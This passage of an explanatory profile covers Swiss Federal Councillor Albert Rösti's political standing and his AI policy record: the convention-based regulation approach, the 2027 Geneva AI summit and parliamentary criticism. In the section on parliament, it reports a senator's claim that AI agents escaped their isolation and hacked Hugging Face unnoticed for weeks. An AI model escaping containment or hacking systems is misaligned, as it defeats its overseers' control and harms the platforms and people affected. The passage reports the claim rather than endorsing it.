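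In parliament the initiative failed by 115 votes to 76 in the National Council and by 37 to 7 in the Council of States. In the campaign that followed, its supporters called SRG too left-wing and said it competed with private media online. Its opponents, who had twice as much money, warned about national cohesion and the quality of news in remote regions. On 8 March 2026, 62.0% voted No, and so did every canton. The No vote was lowest in Schwyz, at 51%, and reached 71% in the city of Basel. A survey after the vote found that solidarity with the smaller language regions had persuaded many opponents, whatever their party, while supporters had mainly wanted to save money.

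Opponents saw the result as a commitment to a strong public broadcaster, while supporters said that people had voted for 300 francs by rejecting 200. Neither reading is easy to prove, because the cut to 300 francs was not on the ballot. The trade association sgv (2026) called the result respectable and said it would keep fighting the fee for businesses, citing a survey it had commissioned in which 76% wanted that fee changed. SRG still has to reduce its spending despite winning the vote.

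The outcome suited Rösti politically. The position he defended as a minister won easily, and the fee is coming down anyway, as he had wanted before he joined the government.

### His standing in late 2026

Rösti has campaigned against the SVP's position on the climate law, the electricity law and the broadcasting fee, and he won all three votes. He lost the motorway vote, in which his party backed him. This is largely because a minister backed by the left, the centre and part of the right usually wins. Some on the right feared in 2022 that he would be a "Trojan horse". In office, he has defended the Council's decisions in public, as collegiality requires, and has moved policy in the SVP's direction where the Council left him room.

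Rösti's position within the government is about to become stronger, because he will be the SVP's senior member in the Council when Guy Parmelin, the party's other councillor and president of the Confederation for 2026, leaves at the end of the year. Parliament is due to elect Parmelin's successor on 9 December. The SVP nominated Michael Graber from Valais and Thomas Aeschi from Zug (Fluri, 2026, *SVP macht Cassis' Pläne für das Bundesratsfoto kaputt*). Graber withdrew three days before the election, and the party arranged to discuss a replacement the next day (Fehlmann, 2026, *Graber ist aus dem Rennen*).

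The departments may also be redistributed when a new member joins. In October there was talk of the Social Democrat Beat Jans taking over Parmelin's economics department, which made the conservative parties nervous, as Grünig (2026) wrote in *Jans könnte Parmelin beerben*. As a sitting member, Rösti has a good chance of keeping DETEC if he wants it.

The presidency for 2027 should go to the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis. Swissinfo describes an unwritten rule that parliament gives the office to councillors in order of seniority, with election order deciding between two who joined on the same day. That makes Rösti the natural choice for vice-president in 2027 and president in 2028. Karin Keller-Sutter has served longer but was already president in 2025, and Baume-Schneider was elected on the same day as Rösti but after him.

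In December 2025, parliament elected Cassis vice-president with only 144 of 190 valid votes, while 22 went to Rösti, according to Bluewin's *Parmelin clearly elected President of the Swiss Confederation*. Before Rösti can become president, he has to be re-elected in December 2027, when the parliament chosen that October votes on the whole government.

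## What has he said and done about artificial intelligence?

### Who is responsible for AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is part of Rösti's job because his department, DETEC, includes the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM, or BAKOM in German). OFCOM handles telecoms, broadcasting and much of Switzerland's international work on digital policy. Two other departments also work on AI. The justice department, which the Social Democrat Beat Jans has headed since 2024, leads the drafting of the AI law. Ignazio Cassis's foreign department deals with treaties and the EU, and is helping to organise the AI summit that Switzerland will host in 2027. Rösti therefore has more say over how Switzerland presents itself internationally than over the wording of its own rules.

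When he took office in January 2023, Switzerland had no general law on AI, and the government saw little need for one. In 2019 a working group from several departments had found existing law broadly sufficient, although some fields needed clarification. The next year the Federal Council adopted seven guidelines for the use of AI in its own administration. BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), the review that informed the government's decision, describes how this position became outdated as chatbots such as ChatGPT brought AI to the general public.

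### The 2023 interview and the review

In early November 2023, Rösti attended the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in Britain. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had called it mainly because of the risks from fast-improving AI systems. Rösti said at the summit that countries should use the opportunities AI offers and take account of its technical, geopolitical and social risks.

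He was more specific in an interview with the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag, published on 12 November. He said Switzerland needed AI regulation and some kind of appeals body, but that it was important not to hinder innovation. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland needs AI regulation, says communications minister*, he could imagine adopting the EU's rules, though he added that AI was "a global issue" and that the United Nations could play a role. His openness to EU rules was notable because his party, the SVP, opposes closer ties with the EU.

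According to The Swiss Times' *Federal Councillor Rösti* (2023), Rösti also said that everyone at Bletchley Park had considered disinformation the greatest risk. This was a narrow summary of a meeting about the safety of advanced AI, but it fitted his responsibility for the media.

Rösti's statements up to this point were his own. The Federal Council made its first decision on 22 November, when it asked OFCOM and the foreign department's Europe division to review possible ways to regulate AI. It left the outcome open, but the options had to build on Swiss law and be compatible with two sets of international rules. One was the EU's AI Act, a general law that places stricter duties on AI systems with riskier uses. The other was a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Switzerland had played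 a large part in negotiating the convention.

About 25 federal offices worked on the review, and OFCOM compared the AI rules of 20 countries. In September 2024 Rösti invited experts from business, research and civil society to discuss the options with him. The Federal Council had given his department until the end of 2024 to report, and he had told NZZ am Sonntag that it would do so by the middle of that year. The report came out in February 2025.

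BAKOM set three aims for any Swiss regulation: to strengthen the country as a place for innovation, to protect fundamental rights, including economic freedom, and to increase public trust in AI. It then described three options, each going further than the one before:

- The government could carry on amending the laws of individual fields where necessary, without ratifying the convention or coordinating the changes centrally.
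- It could ratify the convention. A minimal version would put heavier duties on the state than on private companies, while a broader one would treat both much alike.
- It could ratify the convention and also adopt rules modelled on the AI Act. This might make it easier to sell Swiss products containing AI in the EU, but it would mean dense regulation.

The review covered only legal questions and left out education, infrastructure, sustainability and *Sicherheit*, which is German for both safety and security. The government therefore chose its approach to regulation without a detailed study of the dangers that had prompted the Bletchley Park summit.

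### The decision of February 2025

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose to ratify the convention but not to copy the AI Act. It would amend each sector's laws where necessary, so a rule on AI in medical devices, for example, would go into the law on medical devices. It would limit general rules to areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Voluntary commitments by industry would supplement the law.

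The convention requires its members to make the use of AI transparent, to assess its risks and effects on human rights, and to let people complain to an authority if an AI system has seriously affected their rights. The last duty is close to Rösti's 2023 proposal for an appeals body. Each country has considerable freedom in how it applies these duties to private companies.

The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the decision. It argued that many Swiss laws were already "AI-ready" and that lawmakers should make only selective improvements. The argument is reasonable where the law forbids a result regardless of the tool used. For example, a bank that misuses a customer's data breaks the same rules whether or not it uses AI.

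The argument is weaker when people cannot tell how AI has affected them. In 2024 AlgorithmWatch CH, an advocacy group directed by Angela Müller, published an appeal in which a broad coalition called on the Council to act because AI can discriminate. Applicants rejected by a program may not know that AI was involved, let alone why it rejected them. A ban on discrimination does little to help them without a duty to disclose and explain the decision. How far Switzerland meets this criticism depends on how strictly it applies the convention's transparency rules to companies.

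In its commentary *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, the law firm Wenger Vieli points to other gaps. Switzerland plans no general classification of AI systems by risk, so it is unclear what will happen to uses that the EU forbids, such as software that reads employees' emotions at work. Existing law also has hardly any tools against systemic risks, which could seriously harm a whole society or economy. But the firm says the chosen approach leaves room for rules like the EU's, including bans.

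Exporters are still subject to EU law under the Swiss approach. The Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH) advises organisations to keep taking the AI Act into account, because it also applies to foreign suppliers in the EU market.

Rösti signed the convention on 27 March 2025. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, by the law firm Kellerhals Carrard, traces the signing to the February decision. The convention cannot take effect in Switzerland until Parliament approves it and the changes to Swiss law, and opponents can then call a referendum.

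The Federal Council asked the justice department, together with DETEC and the foreign department, to prepare a draft bill for public consultation by the end of 2026. Cantons, parties and associations comment on such drafts before the government sends a bill to parliament. The draft was to cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. In October 2025, the Federal Office of Justice held a working day to gather ideas on how to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention, and sent participants the material in *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (Bundesamt für Justiz, 2025).

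A year later the government was still working on the binding rules. On 28 October 2026 the Council took note of progress and of OFCOM's first results, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). Alongside the law, it planned guidelines, voluntary commitments and a survey of where public authorities use AI and what risks this creates. It had not yet published a draft of the law, almost three years after Rösti said that Switzerland needed regulation.

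### How the AI summit came to Geneva

Rösti told other governments at Bletchley Park that Switzerland was interested in hosting an AI summit. In February 2025, the day before the Council's decision on regulation, he suggested Geneva as the venue at a news conference during the AI summit in Paris. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland* reported that he had 2026 in mind but acknowledged that the government still had to discuss the proposal.

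Rösti and Cassis then made the case for the summit to their colleagues. Drafts of their papers, collected in *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (UVEK und EDA, 2026), show that much of their case concerned Switzerland's own interests. They argued that the summit would advertise Swiss research and companies and encourage smaller firms to use AI. It would also help Geneva, which was losing international jobs because of American cuts, while UN headquarters wanted to move parts of digital policy to New York. They presented Switzerland as a bridge-builder in an increasingly divided world. The dangers they named included discrimination, opaque decisions, misuse of personal data and growing inequality between countries.

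Rösti and Cassis proposed a meeting of ministers for about 5 million francs. Britain had spent roughly 43 million on its summit, and France 13 million euros without security. Inviting heads of state and government would have brought more attention but cost several million francs more. Rösti and Cassis thought Switzerland would lose less by not inviting them than a large country with a powerful president would.

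On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council announced in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) that it wanted to hold the summit. It ruled out additional federal money, so DETEC had to find 2 million francs in its own budget. The foreign department contributed staff and services worth about 1.4 million, and outside partners were to supply most of the rest. By December the organisers had pledges of 2.5 million francs from cantons, companies, foundations and universities, some of them still verbal.

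Switzerland also had to win over India, which was hosting the next summit and would help choose the host after that. Other countries were interested in hosting too. The draft budget set aside 130,000 francs for the bid, including a stand and a Swiss event in India. The President of the Confederation, Guy Parmelin, secured Geneva as the venue when he met Prime Minister Narendra Modi in New Delhi in February 2026.

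In August 2026 the Federal Council (2026) set the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. DETEC leads the preparations, and Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, coordinates them as the Council's delegate. The estimated cost had risen to around 6 million francs.

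The Council promised that sponsors' money would not influence the official agenda or the political results. But under a package the two departments had drawn up earlier, partners paying at least 250,000 francs would get a place on a panel in the official programme and two seats at a VIP dinner. A panel seat gives a company a platform that critics without such a budget would have to get some other way, though it does not give the company control of the agenda.

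### "Minimal" international rules

Rösti set out his own priorities at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with thousands of participants from 170 countries. Speaking on behalf of dozens of states, he called for AI governance that puts people at the centre and for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process that includes companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to regulate the technology quickly.

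Two days later Rösti told journalists that international rules were desirable but should be "minimal", and that it was up to the UN to propose them. According to Corriere del Ticino's *IA* (2026), he also wanted the industry to create a system for certifying companies that follow good practice. He hoped the 2027 summit would present Switzerland as a centre of innovation and attract AI companies. He said the summit's final message should not concentrate on the threats from AI.

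He gave a realistic reason for modest expectations, which was that the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI capacity, so Switzerland can offer advice as a neutral intermediary but cannot impose anything. On the same day, in a speech published as *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, Rösti (2026) said that responsible innovation and technological progress "reinforce one another". That is often true, since people are more likely to use products they trust. But the two conflict when a safety rule would delay a product, and the principle does not settle what a government should do then.

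He repeated the message on 15 September in Bern, at a forum held by digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes digitalisation. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) quoted him as saying that the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects. On trust, he said that no country could on its own answer the open questions about regulation. According to La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l'IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026), he also said the summit would provide a framework for the Swiss debate but would not replace domestic politics.

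The association is coordinating an AI action plan for Switzerland, which Rösti had encouraged at its forum the year before. In a press release, digitalswitzerland (2026) called the plan the central Swiss contribution to the summit and said it was meant to speed up the responsible adoption of AI.

Rösti said much the same in 2023. Both times he wanted rules, warned against hindering innovation and saw a role for the UN. The word "minimal" referred to international rules, whereas in 2023 he was talking mainly about Switzerland, so it does not show that he now wants a weaker Swiss law.

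Reports of his 2026 appearances do not mention two of his earlier ideas, the appeals body and the adoption of EU rules. The Council had by then decided against copying the AI Act, and collegiality would have kept him from reopening the question in public whatever he thought. Industry certification is a much lighter instrument than an appeals body, because it shows customers which companies follow good practice but gives people harmed by an AI system nowhere to complain. He may have left the handling of complaints to the justice department's draft.

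Rösti's emphasis has changed more clearly than his position. In 2023 he made news as an SVP minister who wanted regulation. By the Paris summit in February 2025 he was highlighting AI's opportunities for society and the economy (Federal Council, 2025), and in 2026 he put attracting investment first. Some of this shift comes with the role of host. But his position, which had sounded fairly strict in 2023, also came to sound relaxed because AI systems had become far more capable and, in the days before his September speech, several heads of technology companies had called for a slowdown so that people could understand the dangers better.

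### Pressure from parliament

Baptiste Hurni, a Social Democrat in the Council of States, made the sharpest criticism two days after the speech. In *IA*, a column for Blick, Hurni (2026) accused Rösti of standing still and repeating the phrase "minimal regulation" while AI developers grew more worried. He cited a safety chief at the AI company Anthropic who put the chance of AI exterminating humanity by the end of the decade above 10%. He also cited AI agents that had escaped their isolation and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and said their developer, OpenAI, noticed only weeks later.

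Hurni wants the Geneva summit to promote an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Neutral observers would report on AI development using scientific criteria, and their findings could trigger a moratorium once systems crossed agreed thresholds. He would also ban AI systems from improving themselves autonomously. He argues that only a multilateral agreement can work, because competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. He also argues that a technically credible country outside the AI race is well placed to propose such an agreement.

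The obvious objection, given Rösti's figure of 90%, is that an inspectorate without the United States and China would inspect very little. Hurni answers that a formal proposal would force each AI power to take a position, and that rejecting it would become harder as public pressure grew. The two men agree that Switzerland is a neutral intermediary with little power of its own. Rösti sees this as a reason to keep the rules few and the summit positive, while Hurni thinks it lets Switzerland propose what the large powers will not.

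Politicians beyond the left also wanted a stronger line. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026), published by the news site Watson, reported that in early October National Councillors from all the parliamentary groups, including the SVP's, called for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit. Gerhard Andrey, a Green National Councillor, wrote in November that the meeting must not end with just a nice group photo. In *Parldigi direkt*, Andrey (2026) argued for innovation through trust, which is close to the official theme, but he expects results that change the course of events.

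The most concrete proposal is a motion titled "International rules for severe AI risks", which Linda de Ventura, a Social Democratic National Councillor from Schaffhausen, and 14 co-signers submitted in the autumn session. It would instruct the Federal Council to use the summit to start work on a legally binding treaty, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from especially capable AI. In November the Council opposed the motion, although it shared some of the concerns behind it, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The Council's seven members decide collectively, so the decision does not show what Rösti argued in private, but it is consistent with what he had said in public since July.

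De Ventura's motion addresses a problem that the Council of Europe convention and the sector-based approach largely do not. Amending the laws on banking or medicine would do little about a dangerous model developed in California or China, though Economiesuisse may be right that existing laws can handle most everyday uses of AI with a few amendments. Switzerland would have to reduce that risk mainly through international agreements, where Rösti has asked for as little regulation as possible.

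Parliament can still adopt the motion despite the Council's opposition, but both chambers would have to agree. They would need to do so well before the summit opens on 21 June 2027 for the instruction to have much effect.
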